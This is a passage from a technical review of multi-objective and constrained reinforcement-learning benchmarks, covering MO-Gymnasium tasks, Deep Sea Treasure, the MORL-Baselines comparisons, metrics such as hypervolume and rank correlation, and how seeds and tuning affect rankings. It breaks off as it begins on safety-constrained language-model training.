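In the half-cheetah task, which simulates a two-legged runner, Gymnasium combines a reward for speed and a penalty for energy use into a single number, using weights fixed in advance. MO-Gymnasium instead returns a vector with separate entries for speed and energy use, so researchers can train agents for many different weights. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the suite, also provides an add-on that converts the vector back into a weighted sum so that ordinary algorithms can run on the same tasks.

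Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium Documentation* sorts the tasks into grid worlds, classic control problems, robots in the MuJoCo simulator and a miscellaneous group. Some examples:

| Group | Task | Entries in the reward vector |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Resource Gathering | gold, gems, not being killed by an enemy |
| Grid world | Fruit Tree | six nutrients |
| Classic control | Mountain Car | time, use of reverse, use of forward drive |
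| Classic control | Lunar Lander | landing safely, progress, fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines |
| Miscellaneous | Minecart | two kinds of ore, fuel |
| Miscellaneous | Highway | speed, keeping to the right-hand lane, not crashing |
| MuJoCo | Half-Cheetah | speed, energy use |
| MuJoCo | Hopper | speed, jumping height, energy use |

In MO-Gymnasium's Highway task, a policy that drives fast and crashes often can be on the Pareto front, and an algorithm gets credit for finding it. A constrained suite would count the crashes towards a cost limit.

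Fishwood, another grid task, is for users who care about the result of each episode. At each step the agent either fishes or gathers wood, and it needs both fish and wood to cook a meal. A policy that averages one fish and one piece of wood per episode may collect two fish in one episode and two pieces of wood in the next, so the agent can't cook a meal in either.

The suite can supply the true Pareto front for some of the small tasks, including Deep Sea Treasure, Fruit Tree and deterministic Minecart. The supplied fronts can contain mistakes, and version 1.0.1 corrected the one for deterministic Minecart, according to Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024).

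Each task's name includes a version number, which goes up whenever a change might affect scores. As of August 2026, the suite's latest release was 1.3.1, from 28 October 2024. It only corrected the documentation, but version 1.3.0, released the same day, added updated versions of the MuJoCo robots.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure, the best-known task in the suite, is also one of the simplest. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and can move up, down, left or right. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more distant ones are more valuable. Each step takes one unit of time, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, count only 60 reachable cells. Each cell allows four actions, so an algorithm can store everything it learns in a table of about 240 entries.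 This makes the task a poor test of methods that need neural networks.

In the original version, the treasures are worth between 1 and 124 and take between 1 and 19 steps to reach. All ten are on the Pareto front, because every more valuable treasure takes longer to reach. The table gives the weighted score of each treasure for three penalties per step:

| Steps | Treasure | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6.83 | Penalty of 10 |
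|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −5.8 | −9 |
| 3 | 2 | −7 | −18.5 | −28 |
| 5 | 3 | −12 | −31.2 | −47 |
| 7 | 5 | −16 | −42.8 | −65 |
| 8 | 8 | −16 | −46.7 | −72 |
| 9 | 16 | −11 | −45.5 | −74 |
| 13 | 24 | −15 | −64.8 | −106 |
| 14 | 50 | 8 | −45.7 | −90 |
| 17 | 74 | 23 | −42.2 | −96 |
| 19 | 124 | 67 | −5.8 | −66 |

At a penalty of about 6.83 per step, the nearest and farthest treasures tie, and every other treasure scores at least 12 points lower. Lowering the penalty raises each score in proportion to the number of steps, so the farthest treasure gains most and comes out ahead. Raising it reduces the nearest treasure's score least, so the nearest comes out ahead. The eight treasures in between are therefore never the best choice, whatever the penalty. With preference weights that sum to one, a user who puts more than about 13% of the weight on treasure gets the farthest one, and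 everyone else gets the nearest.

As in the robot example, choosing randomly between policies removes the inward bend in the Pareto front. A submarine that tosses a coin to choose between the nearest and farthest treasures collects 62.5 units in 10 steps on average, which is more treasure in fewer steps than always going to the treasure worth 50, which takes 14 steps.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) redesigned the Deep Sea Treasure map so that weighted sums could solve it, making each treasure the best choice for about 10% of the possible weights. MO-Gymnasium also uses an altered map by default. Its front is convex, meaning that it bulges outward, and its most valuable treasure is worth 23.7 (Farama Foundation, *Deep-Sea-Treasure*). MO-Gymnasium provides the original values as Deep-Sea-Treasure-Concave, and Farama Foundation's *Grid-World* also lists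 a harder, mirrored version of the concave map. A paper that reports success on "Deep Sea Treasure" may therefore have used a map where weighted sums can find every treasure or one where they can find only two.

### MORL-Baselines and the 2023 comparison

MORL-Baselines, the companion library, contains implementations of algorithms that work in quite different ways:

- Multi-policy Q-learning repeats an ordinary algorithm with many different preference weights and collects the resulting policies.
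- Pareto Q-learning uses no weights. For each state and action, it stores a whole set of undominated outcomes instead of a single value. It needs a small task without randomness.
- Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) train a network to predict which action will lead to a desired return on each objective.
- Envelope and CAPQL train a single preference-conditioned network.
- PGMORL maintains a population of policies and predicts which ones, trained further with which weights, would improve the front most.
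- GPI-LS chooses the most promising weights to train on next and combines the policies it has already learned. GPI-PD also learns a model of the environment, which helps it decide which past experience to learn from.

MORL-Baselines' *Overview* lists several later additions, including a version of PPO for non-linear utility functions and MORL/D, which can handle both the utility of the average return and the utility of single episodes.

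The library calculates hypervolume, expected utility and, when a reference front is available, maximum utility loss and inverted generational distance. Before version 1.2.0, it also logged sparsity automatically. *Recent Releases of morl-baselines*, a page on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, dates that version to 6 August 2025. The release notes reproduced there give no reason for the change, but a good one would be that sparsity tends to penalise better fronts.

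The shared training records are in a public database called Open RL Benchmark. It stores each run's training scores, the fronts found, the settings and the exact code version, so readers can check whether a baseline had sensible settings.

To fill the database, Felten and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on the tasks it supports, which took about three months of computing. They present the results almost entirely as plots, with 95% confidence intervals:

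| Task | Objectives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex | 2 | Pareto Q-learning and GPI-LS find the whole front |
| Deep Sea Treasure, concave | 2 | Pareto Q-learning finds the whole front; weighted-sum methods get stuck |
| Fruit Tree | 6 | Pareto Q-learning finds the whole front |
| Minecart | 3 | GPI-PD leads, and PCN beats Envelope |
| Half-Cheetah | 2 | GPI methods lead on hypervolume and expected utility; PGMORL and CAPQL have better sparsity |
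| Hopper with three objectives; Lunar Lander with continuous controls | 3 and 4 | no clear differences |
| Lunar Lander with discrete controls; Highway; Reacher (a robot arm) | 3 or 4 | GPI methods beat Envelope and PCN on hypervolume and expected utility |

The results on the small tasks are the most trustworthy because the true Pareto front is known and the outcome can be predicted mathematically. For example, GPI-LS relies on weighted sums, so it can find every treasure on the convex map but not on the concave one.

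On the other tasks, the GPI methods usually come first, but the comparison favours them in several ways. PGMORL builds on PPO, while the GPI methods and CAPQL build on newer algorithms that learn more from each step. Felten and colleagues think this difference matters a great deal and that PGMORL would probably do better with a newer algorithm. They also think Envelope could improve with techniques that GPI-LS already uses. Four of the five people who developed the GPI methods also helped write the toolkit, which may have helped in choosing those methods' settings.

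How algorithms compare also depends on whether training effort is measured in steps or in time. PGMORL looks poor when performance is plotted against training steps, but on the two-objective version of Hopper it does much better when performance is plotted against time, because each of its steps takes little time. On Minecart, PCN needs more steps than the GPI methods but is indistinguishable from them when measured by time. The number of steps is more relevant for a real robot, where each step is slow and may cause damage, while time is more relevant for a fast simulator.

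Felten and colleagues warn that their results are a proof of concept and not evidence of differences between the algorithms, since they tuned few settings and consider ten runs too few for firm statistical claims. However, the same paper describes GPI-PD as significantly better than all the algorithms it was compared with on Minecart.

### Weighted sums on the concave map

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, responded to the toolkit's call for more careful tuning. They compared three of its methods on the concave map, with ten seeds each. One was Q-learning with a weighted sum, trained separately for 11 evenly spaced weights. Another was Pareto Q-learning. The third replaced the weighted sum with the Chebyshev function, which picks the outcome whose worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$ is smallest:

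$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \max_i\ w_i\,|v_i - z_i|.$$

This function can select treasures in the middle. Suppose the ideal is a treasure of 124 in one step, and each extra step counts as much as 5.7 units of missing treasure. The treasure worth 50 falls short by 74 units of treasure and by 13 steps, which also count as about 74, so its worst shortfall is about 74. The worst shortfall is 103 for the farthest treasure, because of its 18 extra steps, and 123 for the nearest. The others are also above 74, so the function selects the treasure worth 50.

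These were the average results after 400,000 training steps per run:

| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume | Inverted generational distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 4.12 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.61 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.14 |
| Published true front | 10 | 801.84 | 0 |

The weighted sum found the treasures at the two ends, as expected, because no other treasure is optimal under any weights. Shah and Jeewa count it as a failure that 11 sets of weights did not produce more solutions, and they suggest that scalarised methods may be biased towards certain regions. The weighted sum's result can be explained without such a bias. They also observe that the scalarised methods found other treasures during training and then lost them. At least for the weighted sum, this is probably how learning should proceed, because the agent settles for a nearby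 treasure until it discovers that a more distant one has a better score.

Pareto Q-learning did even better than the table shows, because it found every undominated outcome. The one treasure it appears to have missed, worth 24 and reached in 13 steps, is not on the Pareto front once returns are discounted. Shah and Jeewa discount by a factor of 0.9 per step, which makes that treasure worth 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46. The treasure of 16, reached in 9 steps, is better on both objectives, at 6.89 with a penalty of 6.13. The missing treasure accounts for nearly all of the algorithm's distance of 0.14 from the published front. Pareto Q-learning also needed much less training than the other two methods, which took 400,000 steps for each of their 11 sets of weights.

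The hypervolume scores show the opposite problem. The weighted sum missed most of the front but got 97% of the maximum score. The reason is the distant reference point, which favours good extreme solutions. It is at a treasure of 0 and a time return of −50, although with this discount factor the time return can never fall below −10. The effect on the score of the two ends is easy to calculate:

| Returns | Time return at the reference point | Two ends | Whole front | Share |
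|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | −25 | 762 | 1,155 | 66% |
| Undiscounted | −200 | 22,462 | 22,855 | 98% |
| Discounted by 0.9 | −50 | 777.3 | 801.8 | 97% |
| Discounted by 0.9 | −10 | 32.8 | 57.4 | 57% |

Earlier experiments fit this pattern. In *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé report a hypervolume of exactly 762 for a weighted sum that found only the two ends of the Pareto front, a score low enough to make the failure obvious. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports 22,437 for a baseline that also found only the ends, and 22,845 for the new algorithm, which recovered the whole front. The 2022 figures are consistent with a reference point at −200, where the same failure lowers the hypervolume by less than 2%. The missing area is 393 units in both undiscounted rows, and only the total hypervolume differs.

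Van Moffaert and colleagues also tested an algorithm that chooses actions by how much they add to hypervolume. It found five treasures and scored 1,040, while the Chebyshev method found eight and scored 959. They attribute the hypervolume method's higher score to finding good solutions more consistently, although it covered less of the front. Their weighted-sum method did best on one measure of spread, which considers only the ends of the front.

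The Chebyshev method found eight treasures in their experiment but only three in Shah and Jeewa's, although both used the same map. The two experiments treated discounting differently, and the choice of ideal point and the amount of exploration may also matter. Using the Chebyshev function to choose individual actions, rather than to select among finished policies, does not guarantee reaching a point on the Pareto front.

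Shah and Jeewa's other task was Four-Room, a larger grid with three kinds of items to collect. Here the weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71.4 compared with 49 for Chebyshev. Neither method produced more than 14 different solutions from 64 sets of weights, so most of the training was redundant. The two methods also found different parts of the front. Pareto Q-learning could not run because there were too many state-action pairs for its tables.

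They conclude that researchers should move from repeated scalarisation to algorithms that learn many solutions at once. On the concave map, this helps only users whose utility is not a weighted sum. The experiments also don't show that the recommended approach works on larger tasks, because the only such algorithm they tested needed too much memory for Four-Room.

Other researchers keep the weighted sum and try to choose the weights better. *SURF* (2026) adjusts them to find solutions spaced evenly along the front. It works with how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and adds a regularisation term so that the outcome changes more smoothly with the weights. The method may be less effective when many nearby weights produce almost the same outcome, as on the concave map without regularisation, where every weight on treasure from 13% to 100% leads to the same place.

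### Environments that change

The experiments above train and test agents in the same environment. *LacaDM* (2025) instead trains a generative model on solutions that PCN found for four MO-Gymnasium tasks and evaluates it on 16 others, from Fishwood to a simulated humanoid. This is a harder test, but the test tasks are not all equally new, because they include Deep Sea Treasure and the training tasks include its mirrored version.

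A more systematic approach is to vary the conditions within one task. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* models this formally with a hidden context that changes how the environment behaves. If the agent could observe the context, it could treat the context as part of the state, and the problem would be an ordinary MOMDP. The accompanying suite, MORL-Generalization, contains variable versions of several multi-objective tasks, including MuJoCo robots and a grid world with lava.

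*BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025) applies the same model to heating and cooling in buildings. The agent controls the power supply to each zone and has two objectives, keeping the temperature close to what the occupants want and saving on energy bills. The simulator calculates how heat moves between zones and through the outer walls, and how much comes in from the sun. The hidden context is either the local climate or how well the walls insulate. Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL, an algorithm that finds new trade-offs by improving one objective while limiting losses on the others.

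In the insulation experiment, one set of agents trained in a single building and another trained with different walls in each episode. Both sets then controlled five test buildings, with five runs per result. For agents trained in a single building, hypervolume was between 9.27 and 9.76 (in units of ten million) in four of the buildings and 8.49 in the fifth. Training with varied walls raised the lowest score only to 8.59, an increase within the variation between runs, and made sparsity worse in four of the five buildings.

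Changing the climate had a larger effect. Agents trained in a warm marine climate had these scores:

| Test climate | Hypervolume (ten millions) | Expected utility (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm marine (training climate) | 10.13 | 9.67 |
| Hot humid | 10.00 | 9.58 |
| Warm dry | 9.59 | 9.25 |
| Mixed marine | 8.78 | 8.80 |
| Cool marine | 8.74 | 8.78 |
| Warm humid | 8.59 | 8.71 |

The drop of up to 15% in hypervolume may reflect limited generalisation, as Liu and colleagues interpret it, or a harder task. The experiment cannot separate the two. Keeping a building comfortable takes more energy in some climates than in others, so even a perfect controller's scores would vary. Comparing the results with those of agents trained in each test climate would help separate these explanations. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the reward at each step is a constant minus a penalty.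 A larger constant would make every percentage drop in expected utility smaller, even if temperatures and bills stayed the same.

### Gaps in the range of tasks

Other suites address different limitations of MO-Gymnasium. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) argues that MO-Gymnasium's tasks are tied to the rules of particular games, so researchers cannot easily design their own scenarios and objectives. It instead tests preference-conditioned policies on resource-allocation problems on graphs. *MO-Playground* (2026) argues that MO-Gymnasium's robots do not correspond to real machines and that its simulations run on CPUs. MO-Playground's tasks use models of existing robots and run in parallel on GPUs. MOMAland covers multi-agent tasks, where the outcome of one agent's policy also depends on what the others do.

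Speed matters more in multi-objective learning than in constrained learning, because an algorithm may have to train dozens of policies to cover one front. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 combinations and six give 3,003. Most MO-Gymnasium tasks have two to four objectives. Fruit Tree has six, but it involves only five to seven left-or-right choices, so success on it is weak evidence that an algorithm can handle six objectives in a complicated environment.

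New tasks still depend on hand-written rewards. For example, to make Deep Sea Treasure harder, Cassimon and colleagues gave the submarine momentum and added fuel as a third objective. The submarine uses fuel to speed up or slow down, and the number of state-action pairs rises from 240 to as many as 355,740. The fuel used in each step is the square of the acceleration, so stopping from a speed of 3 in a single step uses 9 units. But a collision also stops the submarine, and the formula counts no fuel for it. Cassimon and colleagues point out that an agent could exploit this to brake without using fuel.

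A policy that rams the sea floor may therefore be on the Pareto front of this task. An algorithm that found it would score better on hypervolume, expected utility and inverted generational distance, because all three metrics are based on the assumption that the reward vector describes everything the user wants.

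## Experiments that test the metrics and the comparisons themselves

Most comparisons of algorithms take the metric, the number of seeds and the settings as given. A smaller group of studies varies these to measure how much a published ranking depends on them.

### Agents that ignore preferences

De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained three agents that differ in how they treat the user's preference weights:

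- MOPPO, a multi-objective version of PPO, receives the weights as an input.
- Unconditioned MOPPO trains with the same kind of randomly drawn weights but never sees them, so it learns a single compromise.
- Ordinary PPO trains on the game's usual single reward.

They used three games with three objectives each. In Tetris, the agent earns reward for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid, and the objectives are eating food, eating the remains of other snakes and avoiding collisions. In a battle game between two teams of five, the objectives are staying alive, gaining experience and destroying towers. Each agent trained 30 times per game with different seeds. The tests used 30 evenly spaced sets of weights, and the published scores describe only the best runs:

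| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | PPO | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.4 |
| | Unconditioned MOPPO | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.6 |
| | MOPPO | 0.37 | 1.69 | 7.2 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.5 |
| | Unconditioned MOPPO | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.4 |
| | MOPPO | 1.02 | 1.97 | 8.8 |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.13 | 5.68 | 0.1 |
| | Unconditioned MOPPO | 0.12 | 5.71 | 0.0 |
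| | MOPPO | 0.43 | 5.82 | 23.4 |

MOPPO is the only agent that can respond to the weights, but it has the highest hypervolume and expected utility only in Tetris. Sparsity separates it from the other agents in every game, but rates it as worse because lower values count as better. The 30 outcomes of an agent that ignores the weights differ only by chance, so they lie close together and get an excellent sparsity score.

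PPO's policies may have been better, in which case hypervolume ranked them correctly. The scores support this for the battle game. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rescaled all returns to between 0 and 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values, so the highest possible score is $1.1^3 = 1.331$. PPO could score 1.330 only if one of its outcomes came within 0.1 of the best value on all three objectives. Almost any user would choose that outcome over MOPPO's, whatever their weights.

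Ordinary PPO is also an imperfect control, because it uses a different training reward from MOPPO and doesn't see the weights. Unconditioned MOPPO is a better control, and MOPPO beats it on hypervolume and expected utility in all three games, though only narrowly in the battle game. Tuning may also have affected the results, because the team tuned MOPPO's settings only in Tetris, the one game where MOPPO beat PPO.

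The experiment therefore shows that a high hypervolume score is no evidence that a user can steer the agent. It doesn't show that hypervolume is a bad measure of quality. But steerability is what distinguishes a preference-conditioned policy, and reporting only hypervolume and sparsity leaves it untested.

The experiments use PufferMO, which extends the fast reinforcement learning library PufferLib to vector rewards. A Tetris run of 3 billion steps takes about 17 minutes, so running 30 seeds is practical.

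### Rank correlation between weights and returns

To measure control directly, de las Heras Molins and colleagues compare each objective's weight with the return that the agent earns on it. For objective $d$, let $W^d$ be the list of weights in the 30 tests and $V^d$ the list of returns. The function $R$ replaces each value with its rank in its list, and the score is Spearman's rank correlation:

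$$\rho^d = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\left(R(W^d),\, R(V^d)\right)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\;\sigma_{R(V^d)}}.$$

A score of 1 means that a higher weight always came with a higher return, 0 means no relation between the ranks, and −1 means that the relation is exactly reversed. MOPPO's scores were:

| Game | Scores by objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing lines 0.874, dropping 0.733, rotating 0.695 |
| Snake | food −0.160, remains −0.655, avoiding collisions 0.959 |
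| Battle game | staying alive 0.520, experience 0.737, towers 0.056 |

The −0.655 means that snakes generally earned less from eating remains when the user gave that objective more weight. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design. Eating remains earns 0.01 and eating food earns 0.1, so the weight on remains must be ten times the weight on food before the two are worth the same. This could explain why the snakes responded weakly to a higher weight on remains, but not why they earned less from them.

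The reversal may come from the weights themselves. They sum to one, so raising one lowers the others on average, and with three evenly spread weights, any two have a correlation of −0.5. If snakes that avoid collisions live longer and so find more remains, the return from remains would rise with the collision weight. Its correlation with the remains weight would then be roughly −0.5 even if the agent ignored the remains weight. Comparing only tests with the same collision weight would show whether this is the cause.

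Rank correlation ignores the size of the response, so an agent whose return rises from 1.00 to 1.01 can score as well as one whose return rises from 1 to 100. It also ignores quality, so terrible outcomes in the right order get a perfect score. Even an ideal agent can score below 1. On the concave Deep Sea Treasure map, the best response to any weighted sum is either the nearest treasure or the farthest. If the weight on treasure takes 11 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, an ideal agent goes to the nearest treasure for two of them and to the farthest for nine, and the ties reduce its score to about 0.67.

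An earlier version of the idea, the ordering score in *GraphAllocBench*, varies the weight on each objective in turn, rescales the rank correlation to between 0 and 1, and averages it over objectives. On three problems with 100 resources and 100 demands, the ranking by ordering score was the reverse of the ranking by hypervolume. In the most extreme case, a graph network had a hypervolume of 33.7 million and an ordering score of 0.54, while a plain network had 7.9 million and 0.82. If the rescaling is linear, 0.54 corresponds to a correlation of 0.08, which means the policy with four times the hypervolume barely responded to changes in the weights.

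*GraphAllocBench* also reports the share of an agent's outcomes that are not dominated by any of its other outcomes. On three problems, a method with high hypervolume had shares of only 9% to 22%. For most users, the agent could therefore have produced another outcome that was better on at least one objective and no worse on the others.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

Tomilin and colleagues used the speed of CRAX to measure how much the number of seeds matters. They trained all eight methods 20 times on each of the eight level-1 tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average final score, using different numbers of seeds. The distance from the average to either end of the interval was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. These figures combine reward and cost and are averaged over tasks.

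With three seeds, a measured return of 50 would thus typically have an interval from 30 to 70. Further seeds narrowed the interval less. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on two easy navigation tasks but around 30% on three harder ones, where some runs never learned a useful policy. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is consistent.

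Published experiments often use few seeds. The original Safety Gym experiments used three per environment, *GraphAllocBench* uses five, and MORL-Baselines and the main CRAX comparison use ten. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still averaged its plots of the penalty weight over three. Three seeds can be enough to show a large effect across many tasks, as in Safety Gym's comparison of CPO with the Lagrangian methods, which uses 54 runs per algorithm. But a 20% lead on a single task with three seeds is very weak evidence that one algorithm is better.

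### What an average over runs hides

Running more seeds makes the estimate of an algorithm's average performance more certain without making the algorithm more dependable. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC, an off-policy algorithm, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 30% of PPO runs failed on a pendulum swing-up task.

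Suppose that 30 of 100 runs score 0 and the other 70 score 800. The average is 560, with a 95% confidence interval from about 488 to 632, but no run scored near that range. The standard deviation is about 367, so a plot of the average plus or minus one standard deviation covers 193 to 927 and leaves out the 30 runs that scored 0. Such distributions are common. By a standard statistical test, only about 32% of the sets of results in the study were compatible with a normal distribution.

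Tanaka and Mahmood instead recommend reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores:

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{u_{95} - u_{5}}{M - m},$$

where $u_{95}$ and $u_5$ are the two percentiles, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible scores (or the highest and lowest observed, if the limits are unknown). With scores between 0 and 1,000, the invented example has an IPR-90 of 80%. The measure needs many runs, however. If 5% of runs fail, ten seeds will show no failure at all about 60% of the time.

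*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives the field's best-known advice on statistical reporting. It recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so that a few lucky or unlucky runs cannot decide a comparison. It calculates a confidence interval for this mean by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing runs and measuring how much the result changes. It also proposes performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above every possible score.

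Discarding extremes makes sense for comparing which algorithm usually earns more, but it is a poor choice for safety costs. If 20 of 100 runs fail and the other 80 score 800, the interquartile mean is 800, the same as if none had failed. An ordinary average can also hide an unsafe run, just as it can hide an unsafe episode. If four training runs produce policies with a cost of 10 and a fifth produces one with a cost of 80, the average is 24, which is within a limit of 25, but the fifth policy incurs more than three times the permitted cost. The share of runs that exceed the limit or a performance profile of the costs would reveal this.

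A single policy can also behave differently from one episode to the next. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) proposes measuring this variation alongside the average return, and notes that a policy can satisfy its safety constraints and still behave unpredictably.

### How one setting overturned a ranking

Tomilin and colleagues also changed the settings of several CRAX methods one at a time. The most striking result came from PPO's clip range, which has nothing specifically to do with safety. It limits how far an update can profit from changing the probability of an action, and the main CRAX experiments set it to 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 had this effect on Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal (each cell gives return, then cost, and the limit is 25):

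| Method | Clip range 0.3 | Clip range 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 / 25.2 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 82.1 / 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 / 24.2 | not applicable |

FOCOPS doesn't use a clip range, and it fell from first place to last when the other three improved. Its best return in any of the sweeps on this task was 71.2, with one of its own settings changed and 500 million training steps instead of 300 million. Its win on this task in the main CRAX comparison was therefore due more to the other methods' default clip range than to how FOCOPS handles constraints.

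Each result in the table averages only three seeds, so small differences are weak evidence. With unchanged settings, PPO-PID averaged 31.4 on Point Push after 300 million steps in one sweep and 20.8 after 500 million in another. A rise from about 30 to 81 in three separate methods is much too large to be explained by that kind of noise. But the cost differences at a clip range of 0.1 are tiny, and only PPO-Lagrangian meets the strict requirement that cost be below 25.

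Cost was much less sensitive than reward. On Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration. This suggests that these methods can enforce a limit, but it also means that comparisons of return between methods that satisfy the limit can depend heavily on ordinary PPO tuning.

### Sensitivity of Lagrangian methods

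Warnings about tuning the Lagrangian method, including the one in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, usually concern the penalty weight's starting value and learning rate. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) varied the learning rate for a simulated car under a speed limit and found that swings in the penalty weight visibly disturbed the learning curves.

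The CRAX results look milder than those of the 2022 experiments. When Tomilin and colleagues raised PPO-Lagrangian's learning rate from 3 to 30, final cost stayed at about 25 on Point Goal and Point Push but rose from 24.0 to 28.3 on the robot-arm task. The two findings are compatible, since CRAX's sweep reports cost at the end of a very long run, when early swings may have died down, while the 2022 experiments follow all of training and use an off-policy algorithm.

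Some of the evidence for sensitivity also comes from researchers proposing a rival method. Stooke and colleagues reported in 2020 that their PID controller made results less dependent on settings. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues described PID methods as still too sensitive and presented their own controller as the remedy. In CRAX, lowering one of the PID controller's settings from 10 to 1 raised the cost on Point Goal from 25.1 to 28.3, so some sensitivity remains, but the effect is small compared with the clip range's effect on reward.

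Spoor and colleagues point out that there is little evidence about the best trade-off a Lagrangian method could achieve. Without that evidence, researchers can't tell whether a disappointing return comes from a badly chosen penalty or from a task where staying safe means giving up a lot of return. Spoor and colleagues trained under a range of fixed penalties, which gives a standard for judging automatic updates to the penalty.

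### Tuning in multi-objective comparisons

Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much tuning could improve a baseline that had done badly in the MORL-Baselines comparison. They tuned Envelope on the Minecart task in two phases:

1. An optimiser proposed values for 15 settings. Envelope trained for 100,000 steps on three seeds, and the average hypervolume guided the next proposal. This continued for 48 hours, enough for 37 proposals.
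2. Envelope then trained with the best settings for 400,000 steps on ten new seeds.

With its default settings, Envelope hardly improved during training. The tuned version improved on every metric and came close to GPI-PD, the leading algorithm on this task. Much of the published gap between the two may therefore reflect Envelope's defaults. GPI-PD still used its default settings, though, and Felten and colleagues say a fair comparison would tune it as well.

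The second phase uses new seeds to guard against the same bias that arises when a policy is chosen for having the highest estimated return. Even if all 37 proposals were equally good, the winner's three-seed average would exceed its true value by about 1.2 times the standard deviation of a single run.

An optimiser that chooses settings by hypervolume could also select ones under which the agent stops responding to preferences. Felten and colleagues warn that a single well-placed solution can earn a high hypervolume, and PPO came close to doing this in the battle game.

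### Equal settings and equal tuning

Many researchers try to make comparisons fair by giving every algorithm the same settings. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten seeds for every method and gives the baselines the new method's settings wherever they apply. This rules out some accidental advantages, but a shared value can suit one algorithm and handicap another, as the clip range did in CRAX. The paper also tests its simple penalty baselines with only two weights, 1 and 1,000, so an intermediate weight might have produced a stronger baseline.

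*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* instead publishes a tuning rule. It tests eight fixed penalties between 0.3 and 1,000. The upper bound for the adjustable penalty is the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. The resulting bounds range from 1 in a small grid world to 30 for two simulated robots. The penalty for the fixed-penalty baseline comes from the same sweep, using a rule that looks for the lowest violation rate without a clear loss of return. Other researchers can repeat this procedure on a new task, which they could not do with hand-picked settings.

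The same algorithm can also produce different results in different code. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on similar speed-limited walking tasks in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds in each. Both versions reached a return near 3,000 and a cost around 25, but the CRAX version levelled off after about 1 million steps instead of 1.9 million and overshot the limit less. Final scores may therefore match across implementations even when measures of safety during training differ.

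### Practices that these studies support

- **Seeds:** Five runs per method are a sensible minimum for an easy task, and ten or more for tasks where some runs fail. Publishing the return and cost of every run lets readers calculate whichever summary they need, including the share of runs over the limit.
- **Tuning:** Every algorithm, including the baselines, should get the same search budget, with fresh seeds for the final comparison. The search should cover general settings such as the clip range as well as those that handle constraints or preferences.
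- **Preference-conditioned policies:** Hypervolume or expected utility needs a companion that pairs each set of weights with the return it produced, such as the rank correlation for each objective. An otherwise identical agent that never sees the weights is the most informative control.
- **Close results:** A ranking that depends on a cost of 24.9 against 25.1 should count as a tie unless it survives a small change in the limit. Tomilin and colleagues tested limits of 15, 25 and 35, but only with PPO-Lagrangian, so their experiment does not show whether the order of the methods would change.

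Tuning takes the most computation of these. In the Minecart experiment, the search used 11.1 million training steps for one algorithm, while the final ten runs used 4 million. Fast simulators shorten the search. PPO completes 500 million steps on CRAX's robot-arm task in 13 minutes, so a search with as many training runs as the Minecart one would take about a day on one graphics processor.

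## Language-model training under a safety constraint: how it is scored and what was found

When the constrained problem moves to language models, learned scores replace the simulator's signals. The reward model $R(x,y)$ scores how helpful answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is, and the cost model $C(x,y)$ scores how harmful it is. Both score only finished answers, so an episode can be treated as a single step in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The problem is then

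$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d.$$

The constraint averages over both prompts and answers. Unlike the robots' costs, $C$ can be negative, which matters a great deal.

### Safe RLHF

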